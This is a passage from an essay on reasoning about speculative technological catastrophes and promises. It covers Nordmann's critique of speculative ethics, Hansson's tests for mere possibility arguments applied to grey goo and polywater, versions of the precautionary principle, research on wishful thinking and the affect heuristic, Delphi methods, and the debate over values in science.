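Nordmann also complains that enthusiasts reverse the burden of proof. People who warned about global warming had to produce evidence, but Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann compares this to creationists who want their doctrine taught because biologists cannot prove evolution with absolute certainty. The comparison is a little unfair, since Bostrom was asking people to consider a possibility,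 not to believe a doctrine. Progress in AI has also made Bostrom's advice look much more sensible than it did in 2006. But Nordmann is right that "nobody can be sure it's impossible" is a poor reason on its own to consider a scenario, because it is equally true of countless others that nobody should spend time on.

Nordmann's most important argument is that ethical attention is scarce. While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read minds, surgeons were already treating Parkinson's disease and severe depression with electrodes implanted deep in the brain. Switching the electrodes on or off can quickly change a patient's mood. He thought these implants raised more urgent questions about personality and dependence than mind-reading did. He made a similar point about new materials, which ethicists found dull compared with molecular factories, although few inventions changed the 20th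 century as much as plastics.

He also argues that some questions about transformed human beings make no sense, because we can't imagine ourselves as something other than we are. For example, he sees no standpoint from which to judge whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi. This argument does not apply to most catastrophes, because we can already judge that an event such as a deadly epidemic would be bad.

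Nordmann sees a use for imaginary cases. Philosophers can learn from an evil demon that deceives our senses without believing in it, and he thinks stories about immortality can help people work out what they want from technology. But when critics assess real research, he wants them to concentrate on the visions used to justify work that is being funded now. For example, they could question a programme that treats human cells as factories with repairable machinery without deciding whether it will ever make anyone immortal. This approach works well for promises, because people who make them usually want funding, but less well for catastrophes. Researchers don't seek funding to cause accidents, and asteroids are a threat regardless of what is funded.

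### What attention costs

In 2003 three researchers in Toronto warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, reported that ethicists had since produced more than 100 papers and reports, at least ten books and a dedicated journal. But much of this work was about distant prospects, so there was a new gap, with the ethics now ahead of the science.

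The editors of one of those books had defended such work on the grounds that raising an irrelevant concern is better than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this ignores what else ethicists could have done with the time. They give the example of devices that let doctors monitor patients from a distance, which were likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals but which few ethicists had written about. They also suspect that speculative ethics advertises a technology, because philosophers who debate its dangers make its promised powers more believable. They want people to discuss the "quality of promises", and point out that hardly anyone has a reason to check predictions about nanotechnology or hold people to them.

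The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. In a passage that Hansson quotes in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), she says that some very unlikely events would be so bad that the best policy includes preparing for them. Her example is the tiny chance that the LHC would destroy the Earth. She thinks that asking whether a question is speculative is a distraction, and that ethicists should work on whatever protects or creates the most value. If ethicists avoided speculation, she argues, scientists would have no ethical guidance about where their research might lead.

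The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Roache's advice amounts to the earlier rule that a scenario deserves attention when the expected loss this would avert is greater than the value of the resources and opportunities it would use up. Nordmann and Rip could accept that rule and still say that speculative ethics fails it. But they don't estimate how much attention speculative ethics takes up, or show that philosophers who stopped writing about mind-reading would study electrodes instead. People who say that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from AI's present harms lack the same kind of evidence. Roache's rule, however, requires a probability, which speculative scenarios usually lack.

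Giving a scenario attention can also create burdens beyond the original inquiry, because people find it hard to withdraw a precaution. Hansson gives the example of genetic engineering. In July 1974 biologists voluntarily postponed certain experiments with recombined DNA, and in February 1975 they agreed that the work could resume with safeguards. The pause was a small, sensible precaution, but more than forty years later some activists still described genetic modification as a new technology with unknown effects. Similarly, in the early 1980s many countries banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Some kept the lifetime ban long after better blood tests had made a much shorter waiting period sufficient.

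Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, has proposed assessing imagined futures directly, a method he calls vision assessment. The assessor separates the parts of a vision that rest on established knowledge from those that rest on assumptions or on people's hopes and fears, and asks how the vision is influencing decisions now. Drexler's vision of molecular factories, for example, combines calculations based on known physics with guesses about how quickly engineers could build them and a hope that they would bring abundance. Nordmann recommends this approach. Because the assessor does not try to predict whether a vision will come true, the method is useful even when nobody can estimate a probability. But a vision full of guesses may still come true, so the assessor also needs a way to decide which visions are safe to ignore.

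### Mere possibility arguments

Hansson's work on this problem starts from the form of the argument. A *mere possibility argument* draws a conclusion about what to do only from what an action might lead to. Hansson describes a negative version and a positive one:

- A can lead to B. B should not happen. So we should not do A.
- A can lead to B. B should happen. So we should do A.

Someone might argue that we should not develop nanotechnology because it could lead to mind control, or that we should develop it because it could lead to devices that clear blocked arteries. Neither argument includes an estimate of how likely the outcome is.

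Such arguments can be good, like the warning to the visitor at the arms factory that his pistol might be loaded, but people can make an unlimited number of them. Almost anything we do could start a quarrel that eventually grows into a war, and so could doing nothing. If someone acts on every such argument they hear, their decisions will depend on which possibilities other people happened to mention. They may also notice only the possibilities that support what they already think. Hansson adds that this is a particular danger when one side of a dispute has more money or more passionate supporters.

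He illustrates the problem with the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. The 1998 article that made this claim rested on falsified data, and later studies found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated children. Scientists can't prove that the vaccine has never contributed to autism in any child, but they can't prove this about merry-go-rounds or strawberry ice cream either. It is just as possible that the vaccine protects some children against autism. A parent who avoids the vaccine because of a bare possibility of harm is ignoring that possibility, as well as the known danger of measles.

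### Alternative effects and alternative causes

Hansson proposes two tests for finding overlooked possibilities. One is the test of *alternative effects*, in which we look for an opposite outcome of the same action. If that outcome is at least as plausible and important as the original one, the original argument fails. For example, critics of nanotechnology have warned that armies could use insect-sized flying robots to attack people. Armies could also use them to gather intelligence, which might prevent wars by making surprise attacks harder. The critic can reply that terrorists could use the robots too, and a defender can answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson does not settle the dispute, but it at least replaces a vague fear with claims that people can examine, such as the claim that better intelligence makes war less likely.

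The test of *alternative causes* is whether something just as bad could equally well happen without the action. Some people oppose nanotechnology because rich countries might get it first and leave poor ones further behind. But this could happen with any useful technology, including whatever governments would fund instead, so it is not a reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular. The test also applies to promised benefits. Nanotechnology might provide a way to remove salt from seawater cheaply, but so might biotechnology. Until someone outlines a method, the prospect of cheap fresh water is a reason to support research in general.

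The reasoning behind this test is easier to see in terms of expected loss. If B would cause a loss L, the extra expected loss from doing A is:

L × (P(B given A) − P(B given not A))

Suppose B has a 5 per cent chance of happening whether or not we do A. The difference between the two probabilities is then zero, so B gives us no reason to avoid A, however terrible B is. Someone who considers only whether A could lead to B overlooks how likely B is without A.

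Neither test is decisive. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* describes arguments of this kind as weak and preliminary, because they compare only some of the possible effects and a fuller analysis will replace them. Passing both tests shows only that nobody has yet found an equally good argument on the other side, so the scenario may still be unlikely.

### Grey goo in five steps

In 2011 Hansson included the tests in a five-step procedure. A decision-maker looks for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions, has scientists evaluate them, applies the two tests, judges how serious the remaining arguments are, and finally imagines looking back on the decision from several possible futures. Hansson did not write the procedure for grey goo, but the scenario is a good case to try it on because it is famous, extreme and has been examined in some detail.

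Drexler used the term "gray goo" in *Engines of Creation* for tiny machines that copy themselves without limit and consume the living world. He imagined a machine that could make a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is enough for 36 doublings, so after that time there would be:

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines

Eric Drexler wrote that self-replicating nanomachines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of chemicals first. The mere possibility argument is that nobody should do nanotechnology research because it could lead to such machines.

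The same research could lead to cheap solar power, better medicine, or defences against self-copying machines built by someone else. If law-abiding laboratories stopped, a secret military programme might be the only one left, and nobody outside it would know how to respond to an accident. Considering these other arguments doesn't rule out grey goo, but it makes grey goo one possibility among several.

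The doubling calculation proves very little, because it applies equally well to bacteria. A bacterium in ideal conditions can divide every 20 minutes, and at that rate its descendants would also outweigh the Earth in less than two days. They never do, because they run out of food, get eaten or poison their surroundings with waste. A self-copying machine would also need energy, raw materials and a way to get rid of heat. Robert Freitas estimated in 2000 that machines consuming the living world slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C would need about 20 months. Faster ones would give off more heat, so people could detect them sooner. His figures depend on assumptions about machines that nobody has fully designed, but they make an overnight catastrophe very implausible.

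Engineers have also questioned how such an accident could begin. In *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Drexler and two co-authors compared a simple self-copying machine to a car, which needs petrol, oil and brake fluid. No accident could make a car refuel itself from tree sap, they argued, because that would take brilliant engineering. Likewise, a machine designed to run on purified chemicals in a tank could not operate outdoors.

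In a 2004 paper, Drexler and Chris Phoenix went further, arguing that molecular manufacturing does not require free-living machines that copy themselves. A factory could use machinery fixed in place. Even if it made parts for another factory, both would stop when people cut off their power or chemicals. Drexler and Phoenix thought somebody could still build a runaway machine on purpose, but that it would be difficult and have no use in manufacturing. They were more worried about new weapons and arms races. Drexler told *Nature* that year that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He had an interest in making the technology sound safer, but other engineers can check the argument about factories for themselves.

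This step rules out the overnight catastrophe and makes an accident in an ordinary factory look very unlikely. It leaves open a slower disaster, caused by a machine that somebody deliberately designed to feed on natural materials. Nobody has shown that such a machine is feasible, but bacteria are proof that things that copy themselves can live outdoors.

The result of applying the two tests depends on which action the argument is meant to stop. The argument does badly against nanotechnology research as a whole. Most of that research concerns things like coatings and computer chips, and it might also help people defend themselves against a self-copying machine. Something just as bad could also come from biology, where scientists are already discussing the dangers of mirror bacteria. The argument passes if it is meant only to stop people from building a machine that can copy itself from materials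 found outdoors. Avoiding that machine removes one route to disaster, and nobody has named a large benefit that only such a machine could provide.

Hansson suggests giving more weight to a possible danger if it is new, if it has no natural limit in space or time, or if it interferes with a complex system in balance, such as the climate or an ecosystem. In these cases, we can predict less from experience, and mistakes are harder to contain. The case against the LHC was weak on novelty, because cosmic rays were already causing similar collisions. Grey goo meets all three conditions, because it is new, apart from its resemblance to bacteria, and it would spread by copying itself and disrupt nearly every ecosystem. These conditions show how bad and how hard to reverse it would be, but they are little help in judging whether it will happen.

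A decision-maker can imagine several futures and ask whether the choice could be defended in each, given what people knew when it was made. They would have to explain giving up many useful products if they banned all nanotechnology and no disaster was ever likely, or ignoring a warning about a device nobody needed if they allowed everything and somebody released a self-copying machine. A ban on only those self-copying machines that can function outdoors is easier to defend in either future, because manufacturers lose almost nothing by it. The Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular manufacturing, included a similar rule in its safety guidelines in 2000.

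The procedure therefore narrows a reason to stop a whole field into a reason to avoid one kind of machine. It cannot be used to determine how much to spend on enforcing a rule against that machine, because that requires some idea of how likely anyone is to break the rule.

A scenario can also fail much earlier, as polywater did. In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported a strange, thick form of water, and in 1969 a scientist warned in *Nature* that it might grow by converting ordinary water until it had replaced all the water on Earth and killed every living thing. Hansson presents this as a danger that people rightly dismissed quite quickly, because chemists already found the claimed properties highly implausible and soon showed that the samples were ordinary water contaminated with impurities. Chemists still had to examine the samples, but that work was enough to reject the scenario at the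 second step and was a very small burden compared with a ban on research.

### What precaution requires

Laws and treaties often address uncertain dangers through a precautionary principle. The version adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. It does not specify how much evidence is needed before a suggested danger counts as a threat.

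The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle combines a kind of damage, a level of knowledge and a remedy. The level of knowledge varies widely. One version might apply whenever a link between an activity and the damage is possible, another only when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it or when a precedent points to it. A principle that requires only possibility defeats itself if the damage is catastrophic. If it requires us to cut carbon emissions because warming might be catastrophic, it also forbids us to cut them, because doing so might conceivably cause an economic depression, then political chaos, then nuclear war. A version that requires a precedent avoids this problem of unlimited possibilities, but it would exclude most of the dangers that Hansson's test of novelty is meant to pick out.

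Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, defended a narrower principle in 2006, that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He adds that the outcomes must be realistic, which rules out fantastic stories. The ban on outdoor self-copying machines fits his conditions fairly well, since it sacrifices so little. A ban on all nanotechnology does not, because it would give up new medicines, which people care about a great deal.

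The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing, because regulation creates risks as well as preventing them. But he accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided governments consider the costs and new dangers of those precautions. According to *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, his conditions are weaker than Gardiner's. They would therefore justify precautions in more cases, and more would depend on how carefully governments compared the costs.

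Betz takes a different approach and asks how much anyone has shown about each possibility. Between the possibilities that people have verified, in the sense introduced earlier, and those they have refuted are the ones that somebody has described but nobody has settled either way. The scenarios discussed so far would fall roughly as follows:

| Status | What people have shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
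| Verified | It is consistent with present knowledge | A large asteroid hits the Earth |
| Unrefuted | Nobody has shown that it fits present knowledge or conflicts with it | Someone builds a self-copying machine that can live outdoors |
| Refuted | Present knowledge rules it out | Polywater replaces all the natural water on Earth |

The decision often depends on how planners treat scenarios that have been neither verified nor refuted. Suppose engineers planning a sea wall have verified that the sea could rise by up to 1 metre while the wall is in use, and refuted any rise above 3 metres. They have not settled whether it could rise by 2 metres. They will build for 1 metre if they prepare for the worst verified case, but for 3 metres if they prepare for the worst case that nobody has refuted.

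In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, Betz (2016) lists neglecting relevant possibilities as a common mistake in scenario planning. A possibility may be unverified simply because nobody has studied it, so engineers who consider only verified possibilities can easily make this mistake. But if they treat every unrefuted possibility as seriously as a verified one, they again face an unlimited number of possible disasters. Betz's categories don't determine how high the engineers should build, but using them prevents the engineers from recording "nobody has verified a 2-metre rise" as "the sea cannot rise by 2 metres".

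### Whether "plausible" means "probable"

Nearly all these proposals depend on a word such as "plausible", "realistic" or "credible". People use these words when they say they have no probabilities, so they may be making probability judgements without calling them that.

If "plausible" means having a probability above some level, a plausibility condition is a de minimis threshold and has the same faults. For example, people could make a danger count as implausible by dividing it into enough separate scenarios.

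"Plausible" could instead mean that someone can describe a mechanism consistent with known science. This is closer to a judgement about possibility, and it explains why the vaccine scare deserves less attention than mirror bacteria. But this definition can let in improbable scenarios, because a detailed mechanism makes a story more convincing even though each added step makes it less probable. It can also exclude real events whose mechanism nobody knows yet, such as the falling stones that French scholars wrongly disbelieved.

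Hansson's tests require that the alternative outcome be "not less plausible" than the original. He concedes that rewriting the arguments in terms of plausibility would arguably let probabilities in "through the backdoor", but answers that the condition also holds when people cannot tell which outcome is more plausible. The condition is meant to stop people from arguing from mere possibilities when they have better information about what is likely.

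The tests still rely on a rough comparison of probabilities, even though nobody has to estimate either one. Someone who sets the vaccine's imagined harm against its imagined benefit, because they can't tell which is more plausible, acts exactly like someone who thinks the two are equally likely. If they learned that one was a thousand times more likely, they would have to stop treating the two as offsetting each other.

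A rough comparison may be enough to judge whether an outcome is realistic. We can know that a stranger is more than a metre tall without knowing their height, and Gardiner can likewise call an outcome realistic without having a reliable probability for it. Precise figures for rare events can also be badly wrong. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, compares the reactor safety study WASH-1400 with the later accident record. The study predicted one core-damage accident in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. Ten had occurred worldwide after about 15,000 years of operation, or one in every 1,500, which is about 13 times the predicted rate.

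*Evaluating the Uncertainties* also warns against rules that always exclude the same kind of information, because what people can safely ignore differs from one decision to the next. This is a good reason not to set a single standard of plausibility for all speculative scenarios. The visitor with the pistol needs no evidence to put it down, but a government asked to abandon a whole field of medicine should demand a lot of it. Paying a few chemists to test a sample of strange water falls in between, and a mechanism that experts merely find hard to believe may be enough to justify it.

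## Separating feasibility from desirability

Whether a scenario can happen usually does not depend on what is at stake, though the stakes can reasonably affect how much evidence to demand for it. Strangelets would be horrible, for example, but that does not make them less possible. But people's hopes, fears and politics influence what they believe can happen. Psychologists have measured some of these influences, and forecasters and regulators have designed procedures to limit them.

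Some outcomes depend on what people want. A runner who badly wants to win a race will train harder, so she is right to think that her wish makes victory more likely. Engineers are more likely to build a machine if somebody will pay for it, and an engineered pathogen is more dangerous if somebody wants to release it. A person's wishes are evidence of whether an outcome will happen only when that person can help bring it about.

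### Wishful thinking

In the 1932 US presidential election, 93 per cent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73 per cent of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) points out that such figures do not prove that wishes influence expectations. Something voters knew about a candidate may have made them both like him and expect him to win, or they may have backed the man they already thought would win. To test whether wishes change expectations, a researcher has to change the wishes and hold everything else constant.

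Most experimenters have separated feasibility from desirability by using games of chance. In a 1951 experiment by Marks, children drew cards from packs after hearing what share of the cards had pictures on them. Drawing a picture won them a point with some packs and lost them a point with others. When only a tenth of the cards had pictures, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none expected to if it would lose a point. Irwin repeated the experiment with university students in 1953 and found a much smaller difference. Across all the packs, 61 per cent expected to draw the marked card when it would win points, and 48 per cent expected to when it would lose points.

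Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 sets of results from adults, with 841 participants. The odds that someone would predict an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it as when they did not, which is enough to raise the share of people predicting it from 40 per cent to 60 per cent. But the effect disappeared when people gave a probability or rated their confidence instead of making a prediction. In nine such sets of results, with 286 participants, wanting an outcome raised its judged likelihood by only about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

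The difference may arise because people asked for a prediction often have to guess. Someone who knows that half the cards have pictures has no good reason to predict either result, so they may as well name the one they would like, while still believing that the chance is exactly 50 per cent. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports five experiments that support this explanation. The explanation also fits a pattern in the earlier results, where wishes seemed to matter most when the odds were even, although that pattern was too weak to rule out chance.

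A few researchers have studied likelihood judgements in more natural settings than card games. Across five sets of results, with 409 participants, Krizan and Windschitl found that desirability had a small effect on these judgements, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the results varied a good deal between studies.

Later experiments suggest that people are more prone to wishful thinking about threats. Joël van der Weele, Jan Engelmann and their colleagues told Neuroscience News that earlier studies had mainly offered people something pleasant, such as winning a lottery. They instead asked participants to identify visual patterns, some of which meant a possible electric shock or loss of money. Gaskell reports in *Research Explores Why We Tend To Employ Wishful Thinking* that participants were worse at identifying the patterns linked to a shock or a loss, and tended to see ones that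 meant a better outcome.

If wishes mostly influence guesses, a survey that asks whether something will happen, yes or no, will pick up more wishful thinking than one that asks for a probability. Probabilities for speculative catastrophes may still be affected, though. In most of the card experiments, people knew the true proportions, which left little room for their wishes to affect their estimates. They also knew that they would soon see the card, and Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people are more careful when they expect to be proved right or wrong. Someone who denies that a technology could cause a disaster in 2080 has no known proportions to work from and does not expect to be corrected soon.

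### Disliking the remedy

People may also deny a danger because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this in four studies, three of them on Republicans' doubts about environmental science. In one of those three, participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then read about a policy to address the problem. Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) reports that 55 per cent of Republicans accepted the forecast when the policy relied on the free market, but only 22 per cent did when it relied on government regulation.

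In the fourth study, people who supported gun control were more likely to play down how common violent burglaries were when the proposed remedy was to loosen gun laws. So the habit isn't confined to conservatives or to climate change. It is illogical in both cases, because the seriousness of a problem doesn't depend on the best response to it. But some participants may have privately believed the forecast and used the question about temperature to express their opposition to the policy, as they might in a real political argument.

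Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) tested a related motive in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* and found no evidence that people deny climate change to excuse their own behaviour. They let some participants take $20 that would otherwise go to a climate charity, while others could only divide $20 between two charities. They then asked both groups how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming, and rewarded accurate answers. About 41 per cent of the first group took the money, so many of them had something to excuse. The first group's average answer was 33, compared with 36 in the second. This small difference was the opposite of what they had predicted, and could easily be due to chance.

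This registered report had 4,000 American participants, about 1,600 of whom answered the question about scientists. It is good evidence against one simple account of climate denial. It doesn't refute Campbell and Kay, because taking $20 from a charity is very different from facing a policy that offends one's political principles. But it is a reason not to assume that every convenient belief is motivated.

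Nobody seems to have tested solution aversion on speculative technology. If it works the same way there, people told that preventing grey goo requires banning nanotechnology will find grey goo less believable than people told that it requires banning only one kind of machine. Biologists who work on mirror-image molecules might also find the danger from mirror bacteria easier to accept if they know their own research can continue. Anyone can check themselves for this habit by imagining a cheap remedy they would be happy with and asking whether the danger still seems as unlikely.

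### The affect heuristic

General likes and dislikes can have a similar effect. When Melissa Finucane and her colleagues published *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* in 2000, psychologists already knew that people who consider a technology very beneficial tend to consider it less risky. This is odd because societies usually tolerate a dangerous technology only if it is useful, so the risky technologies in use should be at least as beneficial as the rest.

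Finucane and her colleagues proposed that people judge a technology's risks and benefits by consulting a single feeling. Someone uneasy about nuclear power would rate its risks as high and its benefits as low without considering either separately. In one study, the link between high benefit ratings and low risk ratings became stronger when people had to answer quickly. In another, reading about a technology's benefits led people to rate its risks lower, and reading about its risks led them to rate its benefits lower.

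In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read descriptions that presented either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and rated both again. The results mostly agreed with the original study, but people who read that a technology had few benefits did not then rate it as riskier.

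That exception is a little awkward for the theory, since bad news about benefits should also produce a bad feeling. And as Efendic and colleagues stress, neither their study nor the original proves that feelings are responsible. Participants may instead have drawn conclusions from what they read. For example, someone who learns that nuclear power stations rarely have accidents may infer that they also supply electricity more reliably. By contrast, one description explained that natural gas cannot power lights or electric motors, which gives a reader no reason to expect more explosions.

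The word "risky" can refer to how likely harm is, how bad it would be or both, so these studies do not directly measure beliefs about what is feasible. But they suggest a way to catch an inconsistency. Grey goo and some of the medical treatments that enthusiasts hope for would both require molecular machines. An enthusiast who calls the treatments inevitable and grey goo science fiction should explain why the machines would work in only one case. So should an opponent who fears grey goo but calls the treatments a fantasy. There may be a good reason, since grey goo requires a machine that can feed itself outdoors and medicine does not. If there isn't, they are probably letting their opinion of the technology influence their estimate of what it can do.

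### Convenience and distance

Psychologists sometimes use "feasibility" differently, to mean how easy it is to reach a goal. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope used it this way in a 1998 paper on decisions about the near and distant future, and used "desirability" to mean how much the goal is worth. They found that people give more weight to ease when they plan for the near future, and to value when they plan for the distant future. For example, a student deciding whether to go to a lecture this week thinks about whether the time is convenient, but if the lecture is months away, the student thinks more about whether the topic is interesting.

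These results suggest that people thinking about a technology decades away may focus on how wonderful or terrible it would be and give too little thought to the obstacles. This would help explain why, as Nordmann complains, people debating nanotechnology begin with an "if" and soon forget it. The results do not show that distant events seem more possible than near ones, since people can still attend a lecture at an awkward hour. The participants were also choosing what to do themselves, which is a different task from forecasting what engineers will do.

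### Separate scales in a policy Delphi

One remedy is to ask about feasibility and desirability separately. In a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of the panel's answers and reasons, and answer again. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method after the Second World War, mainly for forecasting. In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi, a version for disputes about policy. He designed it to bring out the strongest arguments on each side, whether or not the panel reaches agreement.

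Members of Turoff's panels rated each proposal's desirability and feasibility on separate four-point scales. Neither scale had a neutral option, so nobody could avoid taking a position by choosing the middle. A member could call a proposal very desirable and definitely unfeasible, or the reverse. If the panel split, the organiser could see whether members disagreed about the proposal's feasibility or its desirability, and could ask for reasons on that point.

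Even with separate scales, a member can still rate a proposal as feasible because they like it. Turoff's definitions also make feasibility depend partly on desirability. To be "definitely feasible", a proposal had to face no political obstacles and be acceptable to the public, so an unpopular safety rule is less feasible than a popular one even if a laboratory could adopt either tomorrow. This makes sense for a government that wants to know what it can get through a legislature. For a speculative technology, it would be clearer to ask separately whether people could build it with stated means by a stated time, whether anyone is likely to try, and whether the result would be good.

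Many Delphi surveys ask for both a probability and a desirability rating, so researchers can check whether the two are related. In *Desirability bias in foresight* (2011), Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht found that experts tended to give higher probabilities to developments they wanted, and proposed adjusting the forecasts afterwards.

The organiser of an expert panel could make a simple adjustment for desirability. Suppose that, across the panel, each extra point on a five-point desirability scale goes with an extra 4 percentage points of probability. One expert gives a development the highest rating, 5, and a probability of 60 per cent. Her rating is 2 points above the neutral 3, so the organiser subtracts 2 × 4 = 8 percentage points and records 52 per cent.

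The adjustment improves the forecast only if the expert's wishes raised her estimate. As with the voters of 1932, her estimate may have another explanation. An expert who has seen a new vaccine do well in trials may know more about it than her colleagues, and so think it both more desirable and more likely to succeed. Lowering her estimate would throw away the best information on the panel. A safer approach would be for the organiser to report both the original and adjusted figures, and to ask the experts who differ most from the others for their reasons.

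### Assessing a risk and managing it

Governments have tried to keep the same two questions apart when regulating chemicals. In the early 1980s, critics accused American agencies of adjusting their science to suit the regulations they wanted. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, responded in 1983 with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report distinguished *risk assessment*, working out what harm a substance may do, from *risk management*, deciding what to do about it.

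The Council divided assessment into four steps. For a chemical in drinking water, scientists first find out whether it can cause a disease such as cancer. They then estimate how the chance of disease rises with the dose, and how much of the chemical people drink. They combine these results to estimate how many people will fall ill, and state how uncertain the estimate is. Officials then weigh that estimate against the law, public opinion and the cost of removing the chemical.

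The Council recommended that agencies keep the two tasks distinct in their thinking and in their documents, but it rejected the idea of moving all assessment into a separate institution. It also recognised that the evidence does not settle every choice in an assessment. For example, scientists often have to infer the effect of a small dose on people from the effect of a huge dose on rats, and there may be several defensible ways to do this. The Council wanted agencies to write guidelines for these choices in advance, so that nobody could pick whichever assumption produced a convenient answer.

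Later reports from the Council relaxed the division. *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended involving the people affected from the beginning, because an accurate assessment is of little use if it addresses the wrong question. *Science and Decisions* (2009) advised agencies to identify their options before designing an assessment to compare them. It kept the rule that officials must not dictate the results, meaning that values should influence which questions scientists study but not their conclusions.

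The physicists who called their limit on the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider "comfortable" mixed assessing a risk with judging whether it is acceptable. Setting the limit was risk assessment, but being an expert on strange matter does not qualify anyone to decide how much risk the world should accept.

Values can also enter an assessment through its definitions. Existential risks are usually defined as threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that "potential" depends on what someone hopes humanity will become. Bostrom's influential definition includes a permanent failure to reach an advanced level of technology. It therefore counts as existential catastrophes both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without much new technology.

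Forecasters who define existential catastrophe differently can appear to disagree about facts. Suppose two forecasters both give human extinction a probability of 2 per cent and permanent technological stagnation a probability of 10 per cent. If one counts only extinction as an existential catastrophe and the other counts both, the first will report a risk of 2 per cent and the second 12 per cent, although they agree on how likely each outcome is.

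Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction. The two forecasters could do this by giving a probability for each event and leaving readers to decide how bad it would be. The choice of which events to study would still reflect the values of whoever makes it. But readers with many different values can use a probability for "an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity", while they would have to agree on what humanity's potential is to use one for "the loss of humanity's potential".

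### Belt buckles and poisons

Some philosophers argue that scientists cannot keep values out of their answers. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough. According to Rudner, that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

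The earlier rule for comparing costs makes this exact. Let q be the probability that a batch is safe, A the cost of accepting a bad batch and B the cost of rejecting a good one. Accepting the batch is better on average when:

(1 − q) × A < q × B, which means q > A / (A + B)

If wrongly accepting a product is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, as might be true of belt buckles, q only has to be above 50 per cent. If accepting a poisonous drug is 1,000 times as bad as throwing away a good one, q has to be above about 99.9 per cent. The same evidence could therefore justify accepting the buckles and rejecting the drug.

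Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how sure the atomic bomb's designers had to be, before the first test, that they would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Compton reportedly set a limit on the acceptable risk. Whether or not he did, he could not have derived that limit from physics alone.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He considered the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child needs more certainty than a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey. A scientist who reports the probability lets each of them judge whether it is high enough, which they could not do if told only that the vaccine was safe.

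Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability *is* 99 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey did not think that having a degree of confidence required accepting a hypothesis about it. He seems to be right about a single judgement, since a person can be fairly confident of rain without settling exactly how confident to be. A published figure is different because it usually depends on many earlier decisions by many people.

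Heather Douglas examined those earlier decisions in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Her main example was research on dioxins, which are toxic by-products of some industrial processes. Scientists had fed dioxin to rats and prepared slides of their livers. Over the following years, different pathologists disagreed about which of the slides showed tumours. A pathologist who decides that a doubtful slide shows a tumour risks overstating the danger of dioxin, and one who decides that it doesn't risks understating it. Hundreds of such judgements may already have influenced the probability of cancer by the time anyone calculates it.

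Douglas holds that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but are never evidence themselves. Scientists may not, for example, call a slide clear because they would like dioxin to be safe. Solution aversion and wishful thinking break this rule. A person can follow it and still demand unusually strong proof before dismissing a catastrophe, on the grounds that a mistake would be terrible. But they should then say "this has not been ruled out to the standard I require", which does not mean that the catastrophe is likely.

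### Betz's defence of value-free advice

Gregor Betz, who also proposed classifying possibilities as verified or refuted, answered Rudner and Douglas in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He agrees that scientists who advise governments often have to make uncertain choices, but he thinks they can avoid relying on values by hedging their conclusions until hardly any doubt remains. If pathologists disagree about 20 slides, an adviser can report the results both with and without counting those slides as tumours. If nobody can estimate a probability, the adviser can give a range, or say only that current knowledge does not rule the event out. Such statements can be as secure as the everyday facts that people rely on without weighing the consequences of a mistake.

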